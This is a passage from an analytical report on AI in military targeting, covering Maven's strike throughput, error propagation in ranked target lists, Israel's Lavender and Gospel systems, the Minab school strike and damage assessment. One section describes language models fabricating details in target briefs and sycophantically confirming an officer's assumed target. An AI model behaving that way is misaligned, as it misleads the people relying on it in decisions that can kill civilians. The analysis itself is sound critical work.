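Sankar's claim comes from a supplier. If the 50 planners worked 40-hour weeks, each strike took them about four hours of work. One person who plans 1,000 strikes in four hours has about 14 seconds for each. Nobody can examine a target folder in that time, so either the checking happens elsewhere and the claim omits it, or most of the strikes go unexamined at this stage.

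The last two figures count actual strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the first-day total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson was more careful, telling Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in reach, and on how much of the list existed before the war. Stanley's declaration, which The Independent first reported and Task & Purpose later confirmed as authentic, does not separate the software's contribution from these factors either.

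The pace seems to have fallen after the first day. If both counts cover the same strikes, the first 24 hours accounted for about half of the four-day total. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, making lists no longer limited the campaign, and staff could in principle have used the spare capacity to check targets more thoroughly.

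### The case for speed

Commanders who favour these tools point to the information they used to miss. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. On this view, a slow staff also makes mistakes, because it acts without using evidence it already has.

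Speed also has military value. A force can strike a launcher that moves every hour only if it can find the launcher and approve the strike within the hour. Klare reports that US officials value Maven's speed because it let them strike Iranian forces again before those forces could recover. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from the US military's own news service, DVIDS, the Army's V Corps also calls the "radical compression of the decision-making cycle" the greatest benefit.

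Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco extend the argument beyond targeting in a July 2026 study of ways to shorten the 72-hour planning of daily air missions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the pair watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets already on his lists. The target list locks 36 hours before the missions begin. To add a target after that, planners have to take an aircraft from another mission and rearrange its escorts, refuelling and radio frequencies, and each change forces others. Software can work through these changes quickly and offer a few workable plans. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocating aircraft might then take a few hours instead of 12 to 18.

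Their other example is ammunition, which runs out sooner when artillery fires faster. Supply staff still compile stock reports and delivery plans by phone, email and spreadsheet. The tools they propose do not yet exist, and they expect the main obstacle to be data that individual units keep in their own slides and spreadsheets.

The strongest part of the case for AI here is that it can save time on copying, reconciling and scheduling, which take up much of the work, without reducing the time spent judging whether a target is lawful. The dispute is over how commanders use the saved time, which the software does not determine. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that planners could use it to react faster or to review plans more carefully, but warn that leaders may respond by cutting the people and hours available for judgement.

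### How errors travel along the chain

A ranked list can be no more reliable than the records it ranks. Suppose a nomination is sound only if the label is right, the coordinates are right, the linked intercept came from that vehicle, and the database entry is up to date. If each of these four conditions holds 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four hold about 81 per cent of the time. Nearly one nomination in five then has a fault, although every component would pass a test that required 95 per cent accuracy.

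Ranking can also push errors towards the top. The detector in the previous section flagged 288 vehicles as launchers, and only 90 of them were. Suppose it also flags 300 military lorries and is right about 285 of them, because lorries are common. If the commander gives launchers the highest priority, all 288 supposed launchers, 198 of them wrong, will rank above the far more reliable lorry detections. Rare targets tend to be more valuable, and their rarity lowers the detector's precision. Unless a second check removes the false launchers, the force will strike the least reliable part of the list first.

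A ranked target list does not show how uncertain the original detections were. A detection with a confidence score of 0.62 may appear only as "launcher, priority 4". The rank also does not show whether the fourth target is well ahead of the fifth or almost level with it. Including the original score would help only a little, because wrong labels can also score highly.

Fusion can make a single source look like two. Suppose an analyst sees the flagged launcher and mentions it in a report, which enters Maven as an intelligence record. In a later summary, imagery and intelligence reporting then appear to agree, although both come from the same image. A user can tell whether the sources are independent only by tracing each record to its origin.

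Shared software does fix some older problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe target lists kept as spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different headquarters. If new information moves a site to the no-strike list, a staff using last week's copy may still attack it. A single shared list removes that danger if someone corrects the master record, but otherwise every user gets the same wrong entry. Outdated records can lead to deaths, as old US intelligence maps apparently did at a school in Minab, Iran.

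A person near the end of the chain may have little chance to notice any of this. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who started out sceptical and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could reject a target, but he knew too little about why the machine had flagged it to have a reason to.

### Invented details and agreeable answers

Language models bring two further kinds of error. They can fabricate details that no record contains (usually called hallucination), because they produce text that is likely to follow from what they have processed. They also tend to agree with the user or supply the answer the user seems to want (sycophancy).

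A model's fabrications may be harder to catch in a written brief than in an image. An analyst who doubts a box the model drew around an object can look at the image underneath. A sentence such as "the site resumed operations in March" looks the same whether the model took it from a report or made it up, so the reader has to check the sources. Linking each sentence to its source makes this easier, but it doesn't reveal what the model left out, such as a report that the site had closed.

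How sycophantic a model's answer is depends on how the question is worded. An officer who asks a model to confirm that a building is a command post may get the evidence in favour and little of the evidence against. Asking what the building is, or asking for the best case that it is civilian, should reduce the problem, but this takes discipline from people who are short of time and may already have a target in mind.

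Current evidence for these risks in targeting is mostly testimony and expert judgement. According to GZERO Media's summary of Manson's account, the US military knows that AI is prone to hallucination, sycophancy, bias and escalation, and does not yet have sufficient fixes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools to detect AI failures automatically, or to warn operators when an output is likely to be wrong, generally do not exist yet. They add that the failures of language models keep changing as developers adopt new techniques. These sources do not establish how often Maven briefs contain invented details.

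Their solution is to give language models narrow tasks in which made-up content is easier to limit, such as preparing versions of a document that allies are allowed to read. The BBC's sources describe a much wider role, in which models help identify potential targets and write the briefs that go up the chain of command.

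## Scoring people as suspected fighters

Most entries on the target lists described so far are objects, such as launchers and depots, but software can also propose people as targets. The best-known case is Lavender. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, that the Israeli military had used the software to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The military calls Lavender a database and denies that it selects targets.

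### Why a person is harder to classify than a tank

A tank is a military object wherever it stands, and an analyst who doubts the software's label can check the image, but a fighter without a uniform looks like any other resident. Software must then rely on assumptions about how fighters behave, as SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo explain in a 2025 post about bias on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If developers assume that fighters use prepaid phone cards, for example, the software may also mark migrant workers who use them.

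Software that scores people as suspected fighters uses records of communications, contacts and movements. Developers start with people whom intelligence officers already consider fighters. The training program finds characteristics that these people share and most others lack, and the software then scores everyone else by how closely they match.

Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Known suspects are the positive examples, and everyone else is unlabelled because nobody has confirmed whether they are civilians or fighters whom the intelligence services have missed. Without a set of confirmed civilians, developers can't simply count how many civilians the software marks by mistake, so someone has to investigate a sample of its results.

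The known fighters may also be unrepresentative of the unknown ones. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Yet most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior.

### What the intelligence officers described

The investigation, also listed in the AI Incident Database as *‘Lavender’* (2024), draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war. They said that Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

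Nobody outside the military knows exactly which characteristics raised a person's score. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These habits may be unusual in peacetime, but in a war that displaces most of the population, many civilians change phones and addresses too. If Lavender relied on such habits, it probably became less accurate, as object detectors do in unfamiliar terrain, just when the army began to depend on it.

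At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was a man, because the armed wings had no women. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

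The check for a man's voice could catch an error only if a Hamas member's phone had gone to a woman. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a member gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. That man's voice would then seem to confirm that the target was correctly identified.

Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but only one gave the figure of 20 seconds, describing his own routine. The officers' accounts do not establish how long the practice lasted. One said that mass strikes on junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which is about when the approval to adopt Lavender's lists supposedly came. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says the check that the target was a man remained the only supervision for many months, apart from limits on civilian deaths. It is therefore uncertain how many strikes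 followed from a Lavender score alone.

All six officers are anonymous. Abraham says in the podcast that he wants at least three sources for a claim that depends on testimony, and often gets four or five. Israel's military censor reviews such articles and can order cuts. The magazine is not allowed to disclose them, so readers can't tell whether the censor removed anything from this one.

The podcast also covers a later report by Abraham and his colleagues that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, kept a huge store of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. He says Microsoft independently confirmed this and cut off the unit's access to the technology. This supports the claim of mass surveillance, but it does not establish that Lavender used the calls.

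### Gospel and the choice of buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says Gospel's outputs include military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures, such as tower blocks, that the army reportedly attacks to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. According to IEMed (2025), a yearbook chapter on the Israeli military's use of AI, staff analyse the profiles from both tools before any strike.

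A family home gets onto the target list because of who lives there, since it has no military features for a sensor to recognise. If a resident is wrongly judged to be a fighter, the home can be wrongly listed as a target. With a tunnel entrance, as with a tank, analysts can at least look for physical evidence.

Less is known about how Gospel works than about Lavender. Human Rights Watch infers that it probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning. The Israeli military told reporters in 2023 that Gospel helped it identify enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Critics quoted in the article called the system unproven at best.

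### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejected the main claims in an April 2024 statement to The Guardian. The AI Incident Database carries the statement as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives, and that commanders must weigh the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also "outright" rejected the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people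 in their homes.

A longer account by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, sets out the procedure. Lavender organises and connects existing intelligence about operatives, and staff regularly update and verify the data. Habsora suggests objects that may have a military use. An analyst then examines the basis of the suggestion and any other relevant information. An authorised intelligence officer has to approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". The IDF says the tools make analysts better informed and reduce errors.

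The two accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. The rules may require an independent examination, but a busy team may spend only 20 seconds on it. The IDF could support its account with records of how long analysts took and how many suggestions they rejected, but its statement includes no such figures.

The accounts conflict over whether the army had software that rates people. A February 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Israel's Unit 8200 supports Abraham's account that it did. He described a tool that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He was promoting the technology eight months before the war, so he had no reason to make it sound worse than it was. He also stressed that people take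 the final decisions. The lecture does not establish that this tool was Lavender, or how the army used it after October 2023.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, urged similar caution in The National (2024). He added that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules rather than because the machines were malfunctioning. That is compatible with much of what the officers said, since people chose the threshold, the training examples and the 20-second check.

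### What the 90 per cent measures

The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so their figure measures precision, not recall, and does not show how many militants Lavender missed.

An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Because the rate comes from a sample, the true number could be higher or lower. If the staff checked 300 people, for instance, the margin of error would run from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Not all of them were necessarily attacked, but an attack on any of them at home also endangered everyone else in the building.

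The definition of a correct identification matters more than the size of the sample. According to Abraham, the staff checked each person's affiliation with Hamas, but B. describes the remaining 10 per cent as people who were not in its military wing at all. These are different tests, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose 90 people in a sample of 100 had some affiliation with Hamas, but 15 of them worked only for its civilian administration. The staff could report 90 per cent accuracy although only 75 per cent were fighters. If the same proportion applied to all 37,000 names, 9,250 of those people would not be fighters.

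The checkers may also have made the same errors as the software. If they used the same phone records, a borrowed phone would have misled them too. A military statement carried by the Northeast Herald describes a similar standard for Gospel, where the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match shows that the software agrees with analysts, which makes it right only to the extent that they are.

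Even a sound figure would apply only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. B. said that officers were under constant pressure for more targets, and that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that 37,000 was a peak and that the number depended on where officers set the threshold. The investigation does not report whether staff drew the sample when the list was at its longest.

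Suppose staff sample a list of 20,000 names and find that 90 per cent are correct, which implies 2,000 errors. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 60 per cent are fighters, so the list gains 6,800 more errors. Precision on the full list falls to 76 per cent, and 8,800 people are wrongly marked, instead of the 3,700 expected if the 90 per cent rate still held. These numbers are invented, but lowering a detector's alert threshold has the same effect.

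Because fighters were a small minority in Gaza, the software would have to wrongly mark no more than about one in 600 non-fighters to reach 90 per cent precision on a list of 37,000 names. That is hard to do with guesses based on people's phones and contacts.

The pressure for targets apparently came from the top of the Israeli government. The opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, +972, 2026) cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

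The officers who defended Lavender compared it with human judgement. One of them, B., trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do affect judgement, so the concern is reasonable. But showing that Lavender made fewer mistakes would require the error rate of analysts who worked without it, measured against the same standard.

### Bias in the labels

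A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If developers label such people as Hamas operatives, the software learns to treat their patterns of communication as suspicious and will give higher scores to other civilians who communicate in similar ways, including people with no link to Hamas.

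More data of the same kind does not correct this error, because the software is reproducing the definition its developers gave it. A test that uses the same definition will not reveal the error either. Even with perfect records, people would have to decide whether to count former members, or those who help Hamas without a salary, as operatives. Human Rights Watch warns that Israel's broad legal definitions could also bias any tool trained on them. In the West Bank, for example, Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups".

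Bruun and Bo also describe how bias can cause software to miss civilians, as well as mistake them for threats. If few people in the training data use wheelchairs, a tool that looks for civilians near a target may overlook wheelchair users and leave them out of the estimate of who would be harmed.

Bruun and Bo's remedies for bias start with data that represents the local population and several layers of human verification. Collecting better data may require more surveillance of the civilians it is meant to protect. Bruun and Bo argue that reducing bias may be a legal duty as well as good practice, since the law requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They accept that states have yet to work out in detail what this duty requires.

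### The presumption of civilian status

The laws of war require attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender reverses this presumption because it rates a whole population for suspicion and flags people for behaviour that may be lawful.

The law does not require certainty that a person is a fighter, and it sets no percentage as the threshold for doubt. Like informants and intercepted calls, a probability score can be wrong and still be a good reason to investigate someone. It is harder to say whether a high score alone can rebut the presumption that the person is a civilian.

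There are good reasons to think that a score can't show whether a particular person is a fighter. Like a detector's confidence score, a rating of 90 need not mean a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the sample check reportedly measured only the accuracy of the list as a whole. An officer who knows that nine in ten people on a list are fighters still can't tell which ones are civilians. The officer needs evidence about each person, such as an order he gave or a post he holds. One of Abraham's sources said that "mistakes were treated statistically" and that officers went ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a given person.

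Attackers also have a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. An intelligence officer who defended the use of Lavender said that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. Yet 100 analysts working ten hours a day could spend half an hour on each of 37,000 names in less than three weeks. Half an hour may be far too short for a proper investigation, but it is 90 times as long as 20 seconds. More checking would have slowed the strikes, but wanting more targets is not a legal reason to skip feasible checks.

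The IDF's own rules define lawful human targets as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities. A police officer or civil defence worker in neither category is not a lawful target under these rules, whatever score Lavender gives them.

The IDF and its critics therefore disagree mainly about what analysts did. Human Rights Watch concludes that if forces acted on the tools' output without sufficient scrutiny, attacks that harmed civilians would violate the laws of war and could amount to war crimes. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, whose analysis of Lavender is the subject of the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), conclude that the system itself violates humanitarian law. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) cautions that the wider claim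 that people merely rubber-stamp AI recommendations often lacks empirical support, and reports an experiment that found no automation bias.

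## Verifying a target before a strike: the Minab school case

A wrong target nomination leads to harm only if everyone who checks it before the strike misses the error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and the main US target database still listed it as military.

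The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Almost everything known about the American side of the case comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Six checks and what they depend on

The Minab base would have been a deliberate target, chosen well in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual procedure. Central Command keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A nominated target must pass roughly six checks, including the steps in US doctrine.

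| Check | What it should establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Current imagery | What stands on the site now and what has changed | A recent image, an older one for comparison, and time |
| Target database entry | What the site is used for, and when somebody last confirmed it | Analysts who correct the entry |
| No-strike list | Whether the site is protected | Staff who add new schools and hospitals |
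| Estimate of civilian harm | How many civilians a strike would probably kill or injure | The recorded use of the site and its surroundings |
| Legal review | Whether the target is military and the expected harm is not excessive | The target folder and the harm estimate |
| Approval | Whether to strike | The results of the other five |

Only the imagery check examines the site itself. The others use records about it, and several use the same record. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and each check catches half of the errors that reach it. If the six checks are independent, an error has a 1 in 64 chance of getting through them all, so probably none of the 20 will. But if the last five checks all rely on the recorded use of the site, they catch nothing that the first one missed, and about ten wrong nominations get through.

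The most useful date in a database entry is when somebody last confirmed what the site was used for, because sites change. If 1 per cent of sites changed their use each year, nearly 10 per cent of entries would be wrong after ten years without a check. The date of the last edit can be much more recent than the last check, for instance if a clerk corrected the spelling of a place name.

### A school on an old base

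NPR (2026) reviewed historical satellite images and found that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016 at the latest. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* dates the wall to about 2017, around the time a watchtower disappeared from the property. Zee News reported that satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that some maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013.

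The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, according to AP's reconstruction of the morning. When news came that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40, the staff called parents to fetch their children. One father who lived nearby collected his son and drove to a supermarket, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions. The munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles at the school, according to Hindustan Times, though AP could not verify the number. The strikes also hit a public health clinic on the base, NPR reported, so the school may not have been the only civilian building that US staff overlooked.

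Reported death tolls differ. Airwars, a London group that documents civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. In April, Minab's prosecutor reported 156 dead, including 120 students and an unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. According to CNN, Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, but AP reports the state media's figure as 168 dead in total. The Airwars count seems the most reliable because it is based on individual names.

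### How the school passed the checks

At least one US analyst had noticed the change and, according to officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry, recorded it in 2019 in a digital system that was not connected to the main target database. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that this information did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs. Zee News reports that others reviewed the building in later years, but nobody corrected the database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. More observation would therefore not have helped unless somebody was responsible for getting the analyst's finding into the record that target developers used.

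The review of imagery just before the strike was a second chance to catch the error. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice something odd can send a site for closer study by computer vision software, which compares old and new images pixel by pixel. He could not establish whether anyone requested this for Minab. The procedure is weak because the comparison that would reveal a change happens only after someone suspects one. A reviewer who sees a single picture of a walled building, labeled as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, has little reason to ask for another. The play markings might have been reason enough, but Bloomberg's sources also blamed outdated imagery, so the reviewers may never have seen them.

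It is still unclear whether the school was on the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked on assessing civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. He said work on updating it stopped in 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. Maven outlines no-strike sites in blue on its map, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. A school missing from the list has no outline, so it looks the same on the map as a site that somebody has checked and found unprotected.

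The same cuts affected the estimate of civilian harm. Under a plan adopted in 2022, about 200 people across the US military worked on preventing and investigating civilian deaths, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Former staff told ProPublica that around 90 per cent of this work had ended. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg's September findings, reports that no one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

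Former team members say a full team would have started mapping Iran's civilian surroundings months before the war and checked the no-strike list as it went. Many of them lost their jobs, so they have a stake in whether a full team would have caught the error. But the school was easy to find. It was on public maps, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. The normal targeting process did not protect civilians at Minab, although critics of the programme had argued that this process and the law already did so, and that more oversight would slow commanders down. But the database entry also stayed wrong while the teams were fully staffed, so restoring them would not guarantee that such errors are found.

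Less is known about the legal review and the approval. The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and that confidence it was military stayed high throughout. A lawyer asked whether a Revolutionary Guard facility is a lawful target can correctly answer yes and still clear a strike on a school if the building has been misidentified. The harm estimate has the same problem, because it would not count children in classrooms if the target was supposed to be a naval building.

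Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and the staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. The rush may explain why nobody caught the error at the end, but not why it was still there seven years after the analyst's note. Checking the targets may still have been feasible. If comparing an old and a new image takes half an hour, 25 analysts could cover 1,000 sites in two ten-hour days, and a smaller team could start with the entries that had gone longest without confirmation.

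### Human error or overreliance on AI

Early reports suggested that AI was probably not to blame. On 11 March The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike. On the same day The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) traced the coordinates to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a kind of human error common in war. The inquiry had barely begun. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that it would take months and include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike.

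A week later Albergotti went further, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare far more images and public records than analysts can. This is plausible for a site with a new wall, a separate entrance and a football pitch. But he was describing what software could have done if somebody had given it that task, and he did not account for false alarms. Software that flags every new wall or roof on 1,000 sites may produce more alerts than the staff can examine.

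In July, reporting shifted the blame to senior commanders. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN report in which three sources described alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen writes in a later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did this out of "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

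The CNN accounts do not give the number of targets with such an alert, which would help in judging that decision. If 50 of 1,000 had one, the staff could have checked them all within a day or so. If 900 had one, the alerts would have been little help in identifying the dangerous cases, and commanders would have had to choose between delaying most of the assault and ignoring the alerts. That would make the decision easier to understand, but it would be a worse sign for the database as a whole.

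In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the inquiry said flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. According to the report, some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

This is consistent with what officials said in March. The officials were explaining how the building got the wrong label, which predated the war by years and so cannot have come from Maven's use in it. Bloomberg's sources were explaining why people did not question the label. In May, Klare still treated AI's part in the strike as unclear. Maven may have ranked the site or displayed it with the others, but none of these accounts establishes that the software proposed the school as a target on its own.

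The July and September accounts are harder to reconcile. If a system warned that the intelligence was old, it is unclear why anyone would say they had expected the software to warn them. The alerts may have come from a program other than Maven. Or officers may have expected a different kind of warning. Software can flag an entry's age from a date alone, but to detect that a supposed naval building has a playground, it must compare the entry with other evidence. Officers who trusted Maven to make that comparison could have treated the alerts about age as a formality. The sources may also disagree because some want to protect commanders by blaming the software, while others want to protect the staff who built and maintained the database by blaming commanders.

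### The unpublished inquiry and the UN mission

Within a week, Cohen reports, the first two stages of the battle damage assessment had indicated to US officials that their own forces were probably responsible. The third stage, in which DIA analysts usually review all the available imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the separate inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage.

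That general submitted a report to Central Command in April. According to Cohen's sources, the command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews had revealed. The sources said the information could have helped commanders who were still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. Any other outdated entries on the target lists remained a danger while the strikes continued.

*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times in mid-October, cited officials who said that the inquiry had been almost complete for several months, but that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The report had apparently not come out by early December. By comparison, after a US missile killed ten civilians in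 Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report.

President Donald Trump first said that Iran had struck the school. In the summer he told reporters "I don't think it was us", though he also told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces could have led to the strike.

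In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at Lamerd, where a second strike the same day killed 22 people. According to Zee News, the mission concluded that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and that the United States had not done enough to verify that its targets were military. The White House rejected the findings. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. However, the Pentagon's own investigators reportedly reached a similar conclusion about verification.

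Because of the delay, it is also unclear whether the military changed how it used its software. Foreign Policy In Focus compares the case with a practice in software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed limit. The US military has no equally clear public rule requiring it to suspend its targeting tools after a strike that kills many civilians.

### What Maven's users expected it to catch

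Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a plausible account of how Maven works, and none of the reports describes a malfunction. Maven combined and displayed the records it had. The entry for Minab was wrong before Maven received it, and the note contradicting it was apparently in a system that did not feed the main database.

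Users understandably expected a program with so many data feeds to compare them. Palantir already had software that did something similar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of the company's Target Workbench, in which optional AI tools scan data for signs that civilians or civilian buildings are at risk. An officer who had seen the demonstration could easily have believed that these tools were switched on, but the published accounts of the inquiry do not establish whether Central Command had them or used them at Minab.

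Maven could therefore work as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not make. Each reviewer could also assume that the software or an earlier reviewer had already looked for problems. A test of Maven's accuracy would not have revealed this, because the software produced no wrong answer. Testers would have had to ask users what they thought Maven checked and compare their answers with what it actually checked.

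After the strike, Palantir built new tools for Maven. A source told Bloomberg that the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. By November the company was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Tools like these might well have flagged the target as a school if they had access to recent images or Iranian business listings. They could not have used the analyst's note unless somebody had first connected them to the system that held it.

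The published descriptions of the tools do not include their recall. Recall matters because reviewers may check less themselves once they have the tools. Suppose reviewers find 70 per cent of outdated entries on their own, and the software finds 60 per cent. If both check every entry and their misses are independent, together they find 88 per cent. If the reviewers stop checking entries that the software has not flagged, they find at most 60 per cent, fewer than without it.

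## Assessing damage after a strike

Battle damage assessment informs the decision whether to strike a target again. US doctrine divides it into three stages, which assess physical damage, functional damage and the effect on the enemy system the target belonged to.

### Three questions about one depot

In the first section's example, a commander wanted to attack a fuel depot so that an armoured brigade could not move for a week. To assess the physical damage, an analyst compares images from before and after the strike, and might record that four of the six fuel tanks have burned and that the pump house has lost its roof.

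An assessment of functional damage judges whether the depot can still supply fuel. It may be able to with only two surviving tanks if the pumps work, but not if the strike cut its only pipeline, even with six tanks intact. The analyst has to know how the depot operated and look for indirect signs, such as lorries queuing at the gate or an intercepted call in which someone complains about the lack of diesel.

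At the system level, the staff ask whether the brigade can still move. That depends on other depots, reserves and how fast the enemy repairs the damage. If the brigade refueled the night before, the strike may have failed even if it destroyed the depot.

AI helps most with assessing physical damage, because people can label thousands of buildings as standing or collapsed by looking at them. Often only the enemy knows the functional damage, so developers have few confirmed cases for training or testing software. They have even fewer for damage to whole systems, because there are only a handful of cases in each war.

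Software can still collect clues about function. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes how the US military combines images, radar, heat signatures and mass spectroscopy (a form of chemical analysis) after a strike. A warm generator in a wrecked building, for instance, suggests someone is still working there. The software produces a list of possible conclusions, and the analyst judges between them.

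### Comparing images from before and after

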